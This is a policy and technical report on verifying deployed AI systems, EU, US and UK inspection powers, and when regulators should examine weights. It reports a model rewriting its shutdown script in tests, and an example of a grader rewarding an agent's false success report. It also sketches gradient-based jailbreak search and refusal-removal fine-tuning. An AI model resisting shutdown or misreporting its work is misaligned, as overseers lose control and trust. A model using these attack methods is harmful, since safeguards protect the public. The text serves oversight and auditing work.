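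Newer systems are faster. *Sable* (2026) needs about 0.015 to 0.024 seconds per token for a model with 32 billion weights. This is 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per weight and token, 40 to 64 times less than zkLLM, although part of the gain comes from a better chip. Unlike zkLLM, Sable does not yet hide the weights, which matters less to an overseer who already has them. Sable proves every rounding step exactly, while zkLLM approximates some functions and so proves a slightly different calculation. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) is designed for commercial APIs and keeps the weights hidden. It ties every proof to weights that the company committed to when it published the model.

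Other designs are faster but give weaker guarantees. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all the intermediate values of a calculation, then reveals a few for checking. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388.3 seconds to create a full zkLLM proof for a model with seven billion weights. The method relies on an assumption, supported by experiments, that a different model would produce noticeably different values.

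Providers need to prove only a sample of their answers. Suppose a company commits to all its answers and an overseer then picks one in 10,000 at random for a full proof. Even if a proof takes 1,000 times as much computing as the answer, total computing rises by only 10%. But a single altered answer could easily go undetected, as with random checks of training records.

### Matching weights and matching configurations

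Even a perfect proof that the approved weights are being served would not show that the product is unchanged. The proof covers the calculation from a sequence of tokens to an output. If the company adds a line to the system prompt, the approved weights process the longer sequence and the proof remains valid. An overseer would notice the change only if the proof also covered the prompt. The proof also would not reveal a filter that replaces the output afterwards.

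| Check | What it shows about the weights | What it shows about the rest of the configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | Which file the overseer has | Nothing, unless the company hashes the other parts too |
| Comparison of answers | Indirect evidence, weak for 8-bit quantization | Indirect evidence, only for the prompts and settings tested |
| Replay with a shared seed | Strong evidence if the overseer knows the full input | Sampling settings, but not later filtering |
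| Attestation | Strong evidence if the approved software checks the weights | Whatever the signed report covers, but not outside tools or websites |
| Proof of inference | The strongest evidence | Only what the proof explicitly includes |

Tests of answers have the opposite weakness, because a different configuration can look like different weights. An overseer with a trusted copy of the weights can look for the cause by changing one part of the copy's configuration at a time. For example, if the copy's answers match the hosted system's once it uses the host's older chat template, the weights are probably the same.

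To verify a whole configuration, an overseer could ask the company to publish hashes of the weights, tokenizer, template, system prompt, sampling settings and classifiers, and to log which combination produced each answer. The hashes would keep the contents secret until an authorised inspector asked to see them. The list should also include the routing rules, because otherwise a company could prove that every answer came from an approved model while sending the hardest questions to the weakest one.

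## What do current laws and testing agreements let overseers see?

European Union law lets overseers see far more of an AI system than American or British arrangements do. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand a model's weights, access to the machines that run it, and the same access the developer's employees have. Government testers in the United States and Britain rely mainly on voluntary agreements with companies, and little is public about the terms.

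### Separate rules for models and systems

The EU's AI Act treats a general-purpose model, such as GPT-5, separately from a system built on it, such as ChatGPT. Article 3(1) defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system that works out from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. The Act also defines general-purpose models but, as Sun and colleagues point out, has no clear definition of an AI model in general. According to Recital 97, a non-binding explanatory passage, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system.

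This distinction helps determine which authority is in charge. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It changed enforcement but kept the definition of a system, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The AI Office, part of the Commission, is now solely responsible for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and for systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The exceptions include systems for critical infrastructure and some that banks and police forces provide. The AI Office therefore oversees both GPT-5 and ChatGPT.

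National authorities oversee most other systems, such as a recruitment firm's tool that uses OpenAI's model to sort job applications. If a national authority is investigating a high-risk system and cannot get the information it needs about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office. The AI Office has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant.

In September 2025, a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app built on another company's language model, of producing obscene material for profit. The developers argued that the model could already write sexual content and that their app merely exposed this ability. According to Sun and colleagues, the court focused on what the developers had added: changes to the system prompt, the settings of the safety constraints and the design of the conversations. It treated these as evidence that they had intended the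 chatbot to produce explicit content. An expert with only the weights could have confirmed that the model was able to write such material, but not why the app did so routinely.

In 2023, Italy's data protection authority temporarily restricted ChatGPT, partly because it found that OpenAI lacked a proper legal basis for using personal data in training. OpenAI restored the service after giving users more information and more control over their data. But the order applied to the service, and the disputed data had already shaped the weights of GPT-3.5. OpenAI did not state publicly whether it had removed or isolated that data, and the authority later fined it €15 million. OpenAI was responsible for both the model and the service, but if another company had run the chatbot, the order would have applied to a business that could not change how the model had been trained.

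### What the Commission can demand from a model's developer

The Commission can begin by requesting, under Article 91, the technical documentation that developers must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. Under Annex XI, the documentation for a general-purpose model must include the architecture, the number of parameters, the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the origin and selection of the data, and the computing power used. Developers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable and potentially dangerous ones, must also describe their tests, their fine-tuning and, where relevant, how the system's software components fit together, but Annex XI does not require any developer to include the weights.

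Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It provides for access through an API or other technical means, "including source code". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on July 20, 2026, is much more specific: access may include the weights, the hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while interacting with the model. The European Commission can also set a minimum speed and capacity, so a developer can't comply by providing a connection too slow for serious testing.

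The Commission may require the developer to switch off logging of the Commission's access, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. This keeps the developer from seeing the test questions and training its model to answer them.

These rules cover more than the weights, since access to the hosting infrastructure should include the serving software. They do not mention system prompts or safety classifiers. Employees can normally see both, so employee-level access should cover them. A developer could object, though, that the rules grant access to "the model" and that a separate classifier isn't part of it. Sun and colleagues' narrow definition would support this objection, but they also note that the Act requires developers to reduce their models' systemic risks, and that the EU's code of practice lists input and output filters among the ways to do so. The Commission could hardly check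 whether a developer had met this duty without examining the filters.

The AI Office has a more direct way to get information about products that run on a company's own model. The EU AI Act's Article 75a, added in July, lets it order the company to provide access to its systems and explain them. It can also inspect premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. It could not enter a head office in San Francisco under this article, but it can request information from there. A company may decline a "simple request" for information, but it risks a fine if it ignores a formal decision.

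The AI Office can also order a company to keep data and documents. This power may matter most for logs, which the company could otherwise delete before an investigation began. Ansari found in May 2026 that OpenAI kept its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and that Google's standard period was 90 days.

The AI Office can use these powers only to enforce the Act. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* mentions transparency duties and bans on particularly harmful systems, such as those that manipulate people. A month of worse programming by Claude Code, like the one in spring 2026, would probably not break any of these rules. The AI Office would then have no grounds to demand the system prompt or the effort setting that caused it.

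### What the Commission has used so far

Since August 2, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover and to ask them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings.

But *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, which the European Commission wrote before that date, describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as the Commission's first choice and formal powers as a fallback. The AI Office had already been holding such talks for a year. No formal demand for a model's weights seems to have become public since August, so the new access rules remain largely untested. The dialogues may well have given officials useful information, but outsiders cannot tell how much.

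The Commission's best-known action over a chatbot used the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, rather than the AI Act. In January 2026, it opened an investigation of X under that law after manipulated sexual images linked to Grok appeared on the platform. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists this investigation among the ways the Commission had already examined generative AI. An overseer concerned about what a product does to its users may therefore not need a law about AI models.

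### Weights as a last resort

The rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, give authorities access to the training data first and the weights last. Article 74 of the EU AI Act gives national authorities full access to the documentation and the training, validation and testing data they need for their work. They can see the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and checks of the data and documentation have proved insufficient.

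Annex VII covers independent bodies that certify some high-risk systems before they go on sale. These bodies can also examine the data and run their own tests. They can get access to the trained model and its relevant parameters only if they give reasons for the request and all other reasonable means have failed.

This order makes sense for many questions such authorities face. For example, an auditor checking whether a recruitment tool treats older applicants unfairly will usually learn more from its data and decisions than from its weights. But the order could cause harmful delays if a system misbehaves only after a rare phrase, because the auditor might have to exhaust every other method before looking inside the model.

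Annex VII also requires the provider to tell the certifying body about any planned change that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether the system needs a new assessment. A new system prompt could be such a change, even if the weights stay the same.

For general-purpose models, the Commission uses a cruder test to decide when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for a new one. Its guidelines set the threshold at a third of the computing used for the original training. Sun and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can disable a model's safeguards with very little computing. The test would miss such a change, as well as a new system prompt, which involves no training.

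The access rules for high-risk systems have little practical effect yet. According to Help Net Security, the July amendments postponed the high-risk rules until December 2, 2027, or until August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

### One model, many system prompts

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice covers configuration more explicitly than the Act does. Companies sign it voluntarily, but the Commission uses it as a benchmark even for those that haven't signed. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories.

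Under Measure 7.1, signatories must tell the AI Office how they intend a model with systemic risk to behave. They must include the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, the topics on which it should refuse, and "the system prompt".

The wording implies that a model has only one system prompt, but models often have more than one. Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, gives the example of Grok 4, which had one prompt in xAI's chat app and another in its API. Only the chat prompt included an instruction to take a truth-seeking, non-partisan view when a user demanded a one-sided answer to a political question. An official who saw only one prompt could misjudge the risk that the other product would manipulate people.

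Chan argues that signatories must submit the prompts for all their own products that use the model. The description is meant to help the AI Office judge whether a company's safety measures are adequate, and one prompt out of several may not be enough. The Code also expects companies to consider the software around a model, as far as they can foresee it. If this interpretation is not accepted, Chan suggests relying on Measure 10.1, which requires a detailed description of how the company has built the model into its systems.

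This is Chan's interpretation, not the Commission's, but it is the more sensible one. It would still leave out the prompts of other businesses that use the model through an API, because the model's developer cannot know them in advance. The developer of the model used by AlienChat, for example, would have had nothing to submit.

Officials also need to know whether a submitted prompt is the one in use. Chan proposes comparing it with prompts that outsiders have extracted from the product. The comparison could reveal that a company submitted a sanitised version, but it would probably miss a short-lived mistake, such as the retired instructions that Grok received in July 2025.

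### Voluntary testing in the United States

The US government tests advanced models mainly through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with other developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, and officials can test them in classified settings.

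Like the UK's Zero Energy test, evaluations without safeguards show what a model can do but not how the public version will behave. The announcement does not mention weights or training records. A company can supply a model without safeguards through a private API, so CAISI may have tested many models without holding their weights.

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026 added a second voluntary arrangement, which invites developers to give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before release. Security agencies decide which models qualify by using a classified test of the models' hacking abilities. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* notes that the order requires no licence or safety test and gives the government no veto over a release. The order also leaves companies and officials to negotiate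 how weights and trade secrets are handled.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) predicts that participating companies will face more probing questions about architecture, training data and attempts to break their safeguards. It also warns that important developers may decline to take part and that the review may be too short to identify some risks. Working out what else to test for is likely to take longer than running a known test. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, typically broke into the Zero Energy network in less than a day, so a team could repeat that test dozens of times within 30 days.

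The agencies had until August 1 to turn the order into a detailed framework, but the government had still not published it by October 13. On that date, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asked which models the framework covered, who had access to it and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner calls the result a "de facto" licensing system, although the order describes participation as voluntary. The government can also apply pressure in other ways. Ten days after the order, an export control directive led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

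California relies more on publication than on inspection. Its law SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. They may redact trade secrets in published documents but must keep the full versions for five years. The law gives officials no routine right to examine weights, prompts or classifiers. It does protect employees who report serious dangers, and they may know about a risky change long before an outside tester could find it.

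### Britain's access

The UK's AI Security Institute also depends on companies' cooperation, because no law gives it the right to examine a model. It has still obtained considerable access. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra with the cyber safeguards off and looked for ways past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5. In 2025, Anthropic reported giving the institute and CAISI several versions of its safeguards to attack, along with details of their design and its classifiers' scores. Those scores let testers see how close a request came to being blocked, information that ordinary customers don't get.

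If the unpublished American framework does restrict sharing with foreign governments, the institute could lose much of this access. The institute received a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, so the sharing had evidently not stopped altogether by autumn 2026.

The table compares what each arrangement covers. "Unknown" means the terms are not public, and "probably" marks a reasonable reading of the law that no court has confirmed.

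| Arrangement | Weights | Serving software | System prompt | Classifiers | Scaffold | Training records | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | Can demand | Can demand | Probably | Probably | Probably, if the developer's own | Can demand | Probably |
| EU, products on the company's own model | Probably | Can demand | Can demand | Can demand | Can demand | Data sets of high-risk systems | Can demand, and order the company to keep them |
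| EU, other high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Last resort, for certifying bodies | Source code, if other checks fall short | Documents and tests | Documents and tests | Documents and tests | Full access to data sets | Can demand |
| EU Code of Practice | No | Description | Yes | Description | Description | Description | Serious incidents only |
| CAISI agreements | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Often reduced or removed for tests | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
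| Executive Order 14409 | Negotiable | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Negotiable | Unknown |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | No | Published summary of safeguards | No | No | Serious incidents only |
| UK AI Security Institute | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Tests with them on or off | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

### Proposals to reach further

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for evaluators inside AI companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The proposed legislation would also require risk assessments and outside testing, and would let the government block risky training. Inside evaluators could track changes that pre-release tests cannot catch, such as a new system prompt or a different classifier threshold. They could also see training records while staff still remember the reasons for each decision. They would need a protected way to report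 problems to the government, or the company could ignore them.

Amodei runs one of the companies that the law would regulate, and large companies can usually afford to comply with new rules more easily than small ones. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios. This possible conflict of interest is a reason to examine the plan's details, but it does not show that resident evaluators would be ineffective.

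*Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a narrower proposal from the group Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants companies to tell the government how they use AI to build new models. The final weights would reveal little about how AI was used to build them.

Ansari's *Beyond Training* looks at what governments could require once a model is in use. Existing thresholds count only the computing used in training. The EU, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. A developer could stay below that threshold by training a smaller model, then compensate for its size by having it reason longer or make repeated attempts.

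Ansari rates 20 ways to oversee models in use and finds that large providers already run the basic technology for 15 of them:

| Purpose | Examples | Basic technology in use |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Counting tokens, tracing requests to accounts | 4 of 6 |
| Verification | Test reports, attestation, cryptographic proofs | 4 of 7 |
| Enforcement | Output filters, rate limits, off-switches | 7 of 7 |

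The four verification methods already in use depend largely on what the provider reports, such as its test results or its record of the sources a system consulted. Methods that would let an outsider check which model produced an answer are further from being used. Google, for instance, sells the hardware protection needed for attestation, but none of the four providers in the study offered it through its model API. Overseers therefore still have to trust much of what companies tell them, even though companies can already control their systems in many ways.

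These ratings are one researcher's judgement. A second person rated seven of the methods and agreed on five. Ansari also concludes that none of the 20 would be adequate against a state that deliberately misled its inspectors.

### Secrecy, security and cost

Developers have good reason to worry about access on this scale, because a leak could help competitors and attackers. The EU's rules address this partly through confidentiality duties. Before appointing an outside expert, the Commission must also consider any contracts the expert has had with AI providers in at least the previous 12 months. This lowers the risk that a rival's consultant will read a company's secrets, but it may also rule out many of the people who understand these systems best.

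Every additional copy of the weights is another copy that can be stolen. The Congressional Research Service raises a similar concern about collecting sensitive details of many companies' models in federal computer systems. Overseers can avoid most of this risk by working on the developer's own machines, which the EU's rules allow.

The EU's power to switch off logging creates a security problem, because companies use access logs to detect theft. If somebody stole an inspector's password, the developer might not notice. To solve this, the Commission could keep its own log during the evaluation and give it to the developer afterwards.

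Thorough testing is also expensive. Running GPT-6 Astra on a single benchmark cost several hundred thousand dollars. OpenAI can easily afford this, but a small developer may not. Under Article 75a, the AI Office can recover the full cost of its work on a case from a company that broke the rules. Companies that comply must still provide staff time and, for model evaluations, enough computing capacity for the tests.

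Users have an interest in secrecy too. Logs are often the only way to find out what a system told a particular person, but they contain private conversations. Ansari notes that the law on monitoring individual requests is less developed than the technology. OpenAI also has agreements with some business customers not to retain their content, so it may no longer have those conversations when an investigator asks for them.

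## When are the weights the right thing to examine?

Examining the weights makes most sense when an overseer wants to know what people could do with a model outside the developer's control. People who steal the weights or download an open release choose their own prompts, filters and tools. The weights also stay the same when a company edits its prompts or retunes its classifiers, so a finding about the weights can stay accurate longer than a finding about the product.

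### After a theft or an open release

Monitoring, classifiers and account bans work only while the developer controls access to the model. Publishing the weights ends that control permanently, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026).

Tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, a Chinese open-weight model, give an idea of how differently a model can behave when somebody runs it without guardrails. The Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI checked whether the model would resist being shut down. It rewrote its shutdown script in 40% of cases without guardrails and in 12% with them, according to 范 (2026), in *DeepSeek無護欄 4成改寫關機腳本*. The 40% rate is therefore a better guide than the 12% rate to a copy that somebody runs without guardrails, but not to a service that has them. The guardrails also raised the model's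 scores for resisting attacks by 18.2 to 47.3 points on a 100-point scale. DeepSeek commissioned the tests, but according to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), the company did not review, revise or veto the findings, and the fee did not depend on them.

DeepSeek now assesses the two cases separately. Under a policy it published on December 3, 2026, approval to offer a model online does not cover releasing its weights, and the company must first test the model without its server-side guardrails. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes three tiers, which DeepSeek assigns separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, manipulation and loss of control:

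- L1 models are weaker than the strongest open-weight model and can go through the standard release procedure.
- L2 models match or beat the strongest open-weight model but not the leading closed ones. They need extra safety measures and approval from an ethics committee.
- L3 models match or beat the leading closed models. DeepSeek may release their weights only if it documents a safety margin below its critical risk thresholds.

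Comparing a model with what people can already download is sensible, because a weaker model adds little danger. But each L2 release can become the new strongest open-weight model. A slightly weaker model released later then counts as L1, even if it would have counted as L2 before.

### What white-box access adds

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors should have white-box access even if the public will only query the model. One reason is that the weights make it much easier to find inputs that break a model's safeguards.

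Suppose an auditor is looking for a string of 20 tokens that makes a model comply with a forbidden request. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are about two million ways to change one token in the string. An auditor without the weights has to try changes and study the replies. With the weights, the auditor can calculate the gradient of

$$\log p_\theta(y^* \mid x, s)$$

with respect to the numbers that represent $s$, where $x$ is the request, $s$ the string and $y^*$ the opening of a compliant answer. One pass forwards and one backwards through the model gives a rough estimate of how much each of the two million changes would help. The auditor tries the most promising ones and repeats the process. The result often looks like gibberish, which a person would be unlikely to think of.

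Auditors can also change the model's internal values directly, without looking for text that would produce the change. This can expose hidden triggers that are hard to find by testing prompts. It can also give false alarms, because it may create internal states that no real text would cause.

Queries alone can show that a fault exists but cannot rule one out. If 3,000 randomly chosen requests produce no harmful answer, an auditor can be 95% confident that the rate of harmful answers to such requests is below about 0.1%. But the test provides almost no evidence about whether a particular phrase would make the model misbehave.

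Studying a model's internals can sometimes provide better evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by matching their politics. If nobody could work out from the model's internals whether a user was liberal or conservative, the model could hardly be tailoring its answers to the user's politics. But large models probably do represent users' politics, so this test will seldom be reassuring.

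White-box access also lets auditors look for dormant abilities by fine-tuning the model to stop refusing requests, which can take only a small number of harmful examples.

Casper and colleagues draw these arguments from earlier research and do not measure how much access to the weights improves a complete audit. Later experiments don't settle the question. Anthropic's hidden-objectives audit did not test access to the weights without access to the training data. In the AuditBench experiments, the most useful extra tool wrote openings for the model to continue as plain text, without examining the model's internals. Anyone who runs the weights can do this, but a chat service may not allow it. Part of the benefit of having the weights may therefore come from full control over the input.

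Casper and colleagues also ask for the developer's records. Setting up fine-tuning properly can take weeks or months of trial and error, which auditors can avoid if they have the developer's code and settings. Internal test results show them which areas the developer neglected, and design documents help them judge whether the developer acted responsibly.

To keep the weights from leaking, auditors could work at the developer's premises, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites, or analyze the weights remotely without copying them. But auditors would find it harder to keep their test questions secret when working on the developer's machines.

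### Testing Chinese models without their developers

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, has published evaluations of Chinese open-weight models since September 2025. It has mostly run the weights itself:

| Evaluation | Where the Chinese model ran | One finding | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | Local copies of the weights | R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests under a common attack, compared with 8% for US models | How many of these DeepSeek's own service would block |
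| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Probably downloaded weights, as CAISI used its DeepSeek methods | It agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English | Whether Moonshot's service censors more |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | Cloud chips, with CAISI running the model | It was about eight months behind the best US models | What it could do in a scaffold designed for it |
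| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Downloaded weights on CAISI's cloud servers | It refused none of ten tasks that involved developing software exploits | What it would do after someone removed its refusals |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | A hosting arrangement that the testers do not describe | It completed a simulated network attack in one of ten attempts | Most other abilities |

An evaluator that runs the weights on its own computers can keep its test questions secret from the developer. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched recent American models on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, but on PortBench, a private programming test, CAISI (2026) measured 44% for DeepSeek's model, 60% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 78% for GPT-5.5. If CAISI had sent those questions to DeepSeek's service, the company could have recorded them and trained its next model on them.

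Examining the weights also helps show where a behaviour comes from. In 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* confirms that CAISI used local weights, so a filter on DeepSeek's servers could not have been the cause. An American company that runs the model on its own computers would get the same slant.

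A tester who has the weights still has to work out what to ask. Testing Kimi K2 Thinking only in English would have missed most of the censorship that CAISI found in Chinese. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in a joint report that Chinese models' behaviour can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect, and the Kimi result is a modest example.

For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI tested an 8-bit version of the model because that seemed to be what the developer, Z.ai, served to its own users. CAISI followed the recommended settings, then reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that its set-up worked. Even so, the model's maths scores were 5–10% lower without a short prompt from Z.ai about how to lay out an answer.

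CAISI did not query the services of Z.ai, DeepSeek or any other host, and it warns that testing them could give different results, especially on safeguards. Concordia's results suggest the difference could be large, although they concern a later DeepSeek model. CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards without adding filters, while the American models had their filters switched on. This comparison is fair for a business choosing between running GLM-5.2 itself and paying for an American service, but not for someone choosing between two chat apps.

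CAISI also did little that requires the weights. Its tests were mostly black-box tests on a privately run copy of GLM-5.2. It left the model's learned refusals in place, while acknowledging that people can remove them, so its safeguard results are a lower limit on how easily somebody could misuse the model.

Testing Kimi K3 without its weights limited what UK AISI and CAISI could learn about it. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on July 23, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. The hosting arrangement limited the agencies to selected cyber tests, and they estimated the model's overall hacking ability from a single benchmark, which made the estimate less certain. The early result was still useful because defenders learned that a model able to attack small, weakly protected networks would soon be available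 to everyone.

CAISI also has a political role. Its 2025 announcement quoted the US commerce secretary as saying that "American AI dominates". But anyone with enough computing power can download the same weights and repeat the tests that use public questions, which is harder to do with a service that may change in the meantime.

### Is safety a property of the model?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (AI as Normal Technology, March 2024) that developers cannot make a model safe in isolation. They compare the attempt to building "a computer that can't be used for bad things".

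An email that asks staff to reset their passwords could be a routine notice or a criminal's attempt to steal passwords, and the text may be identical in both cases. The model has no information about who will send the email or who will receive it. A company's email filter and its rules for resetting passwords may therefore prevent more harm than another round of refusal training.

The comparison with a computer works less well for models that carry out complex tasks themselves. Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, whereas a computer's owner would have to plan the attack. Whether such an attack is a crime still depends on the context, since security testers run the same attacks with permission, but how much help a criminal can get depends much more on the model.

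*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, takes a middle position: some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings. This is right but doesn't settle which to examine. A better guide is who controls the configuration. Let $h(\theta, c)$ be the harm expected from weights $\theta$ in configuration $c$. For a company's product today, the relevant quantity is $h(\theta, c_{\text{today}})$. For a stolen or openly released model, it is

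$$\max_{\theta' \in A(\theta),\; c \in C} h(\theta', c)$$

where $A(\theta)$ contains the original weights and any versions that the new owner could make by fine-tuning, and $C$ contains the configurations that this person could afford to build.

Narayanan and Kapoor are mostly right about the danger of the deployed product. The danger of the weights outside the developer's control also depends on the configuration, but the developer no longer chooses it, so the developer and the government have to judge the weights before they leave its control. If the weights would be dangerous in a thief's hands, that does not necessarily make the product dangerous, because its safeguards may work. If a thief could do little harm with them, that is reassuring about misuse of the product, unless the product has tools or helper models that the thief would lack.

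Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) call models a "decidedly suboptimal regulatory target" in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, because powerful systems combine several models with other software and their abilities also depend on how much computing they use while running. Their example is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024 that outperformed many larger models in maths and programming but would almost certainly have fallen below California's proposed threshold for training computation. They would instead regulate companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI research or computing.

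This is a good argument against using a model's size to decide which developers the law covers. It is much weaker against examining weights once a developer is covered, and Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some requirements may concern a model's properties. Regulating companies also leaves a gap after an open release, because thousands of people may run the model and most of them will spend far too little to be covered. Rules for the original developer can help only if they apply before the release.

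Which evidence matters most depends on what an overseer is investigating, as three examples show.

### Could a stolen model help with a serious attack?

Here the overseer should start with the weights and ignore the product's system prompt and classifiers, which the thief would not need. The work could go as follows:

1. Fine-tune a copy to remove its refusals, then check on harmless tasks that this has not damaged its abilities.
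2. Give it the best scaffold and tools that a thief could plausibly obtain, including any that the developer keeps on the same servers.
3. Have specialists set realistic tasks, and allow as many attempts as the thief could pay for.
4. Repeat the tasks with the strongest model that anyone can already download.

The last step measures how much the theft would add. If $P_{\text{stolen}}$ and $P_{\text{open}}$ are the success rates with the two models, the extra help is

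$$\Delta = P_{\text{stolen}} - P_{\text{open}}$$

If attackers succeed in 30% of attempts with the stolen model and 25% with the open one, the theft adds five percentage points to their success rate. If they succeed in only 2% of attempts with the open model, the theft adds 28 points. This difference goes out of date as open models improve. In July 2026, AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the best closed models on hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

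The cost of running the model also matters. AISI paid about $85 for one long attempt at its simulated network attack with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A criminal who can make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude may not need the best model, if the cheaper one can do the task at all. AISI's figures use advertised prices, but a thief with stolen weights would have to find enough chips to run them.

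In any capability test, a failure is weaker evidence than a success. AISI, for example, thinks its tests slightly underestimated open models because it did not tune its set-up for them.

### Why did a chatbot give harmful advice on a particular day?

Suppose a user reports that on March 3 a chatbot recommended a dangerous combination of painkillers. The current weights may be different from the ones that answered, and even the right weights would not explain the answer alone. The investigator needs to rebuild the system as it was for that request:

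| Record | Why the investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint, with any adapters | To run the weights that served the request, which may since have been replaced under the same name |
| Tokenizer and chat template | To turn the conversation into the same sequence of tokens |
| Serving software, number format and type of chip | To reproduce rounding errors and known faults |
| Sampling settings and seed | To find out how likely the answer was, and if possible replay it |
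| System prompt, earlier messages and stored memories | To recover everything the model received about the task and the user |
| Versions and thresholds of the classifiers, with the routing rules | To find out which model answered and whether a check should have stopped it |
| Tool descriptions and results | To see what the search returned that day, since web pages change |
| Logs of the request, the response and any errors | To link all these versions to this conversation and confirm what the user saw |

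The logs come first because they record which versions handled the request, and the other records are of little use without that information. If the company has deleted the logs, the user's screenshots may prove what the chatbot wrote but not why it wrote it.

Exact replay will often be impossible, so the investigator should run the rebuilt system many times and then change one part at a time. In an invented example, the rebuilt system recommends the dangerous combination in 82 of 200 runs. Removing a web page with a wrong dose reduces the count to 3. Restoring the page but removing a line in the system prompt that demands very short answers reduces it to 6. Most of the dangerous recommendations therefore came from the page and the prompt line together, perhaps because short answers left the model no room to question the dose. An investigator who tested either one without the other would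 have missed this.

Such experiments show why the system was likely to give the advice, but blame also depends on whether the company knew about the risk and what it could reasonably have done.

### Did training reward deception?

An overseer who wants to know whether training rewarded deception needs the training records most. Deceptive behaviour in the final model does not prove that training rewarded it, because the model could have picked it up from ordinary text. 刘 (2026) notes in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that DeepSeek's policy distinguishes between a model that can deceive and one that is inclined to.

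The most direct evidence would be the model's saved attempts during reinforcement learning, with their scores. For each task $x$, the overseer can compare the average reward $R$ of deceptive and honest attempts:

$$D(x) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid x, \text{deceptive}] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid x, \text{honest}]$$

Suppose a programming agent fails to fix a bug, and the grader gives it 0.9 for falsely reporting success but 0.3 for admitting the failure. Then $D$ is 0.6, and training makes the false report more likely. This can happen without anyone intending it, for example when the grader reads the agent's report but never runs the program.

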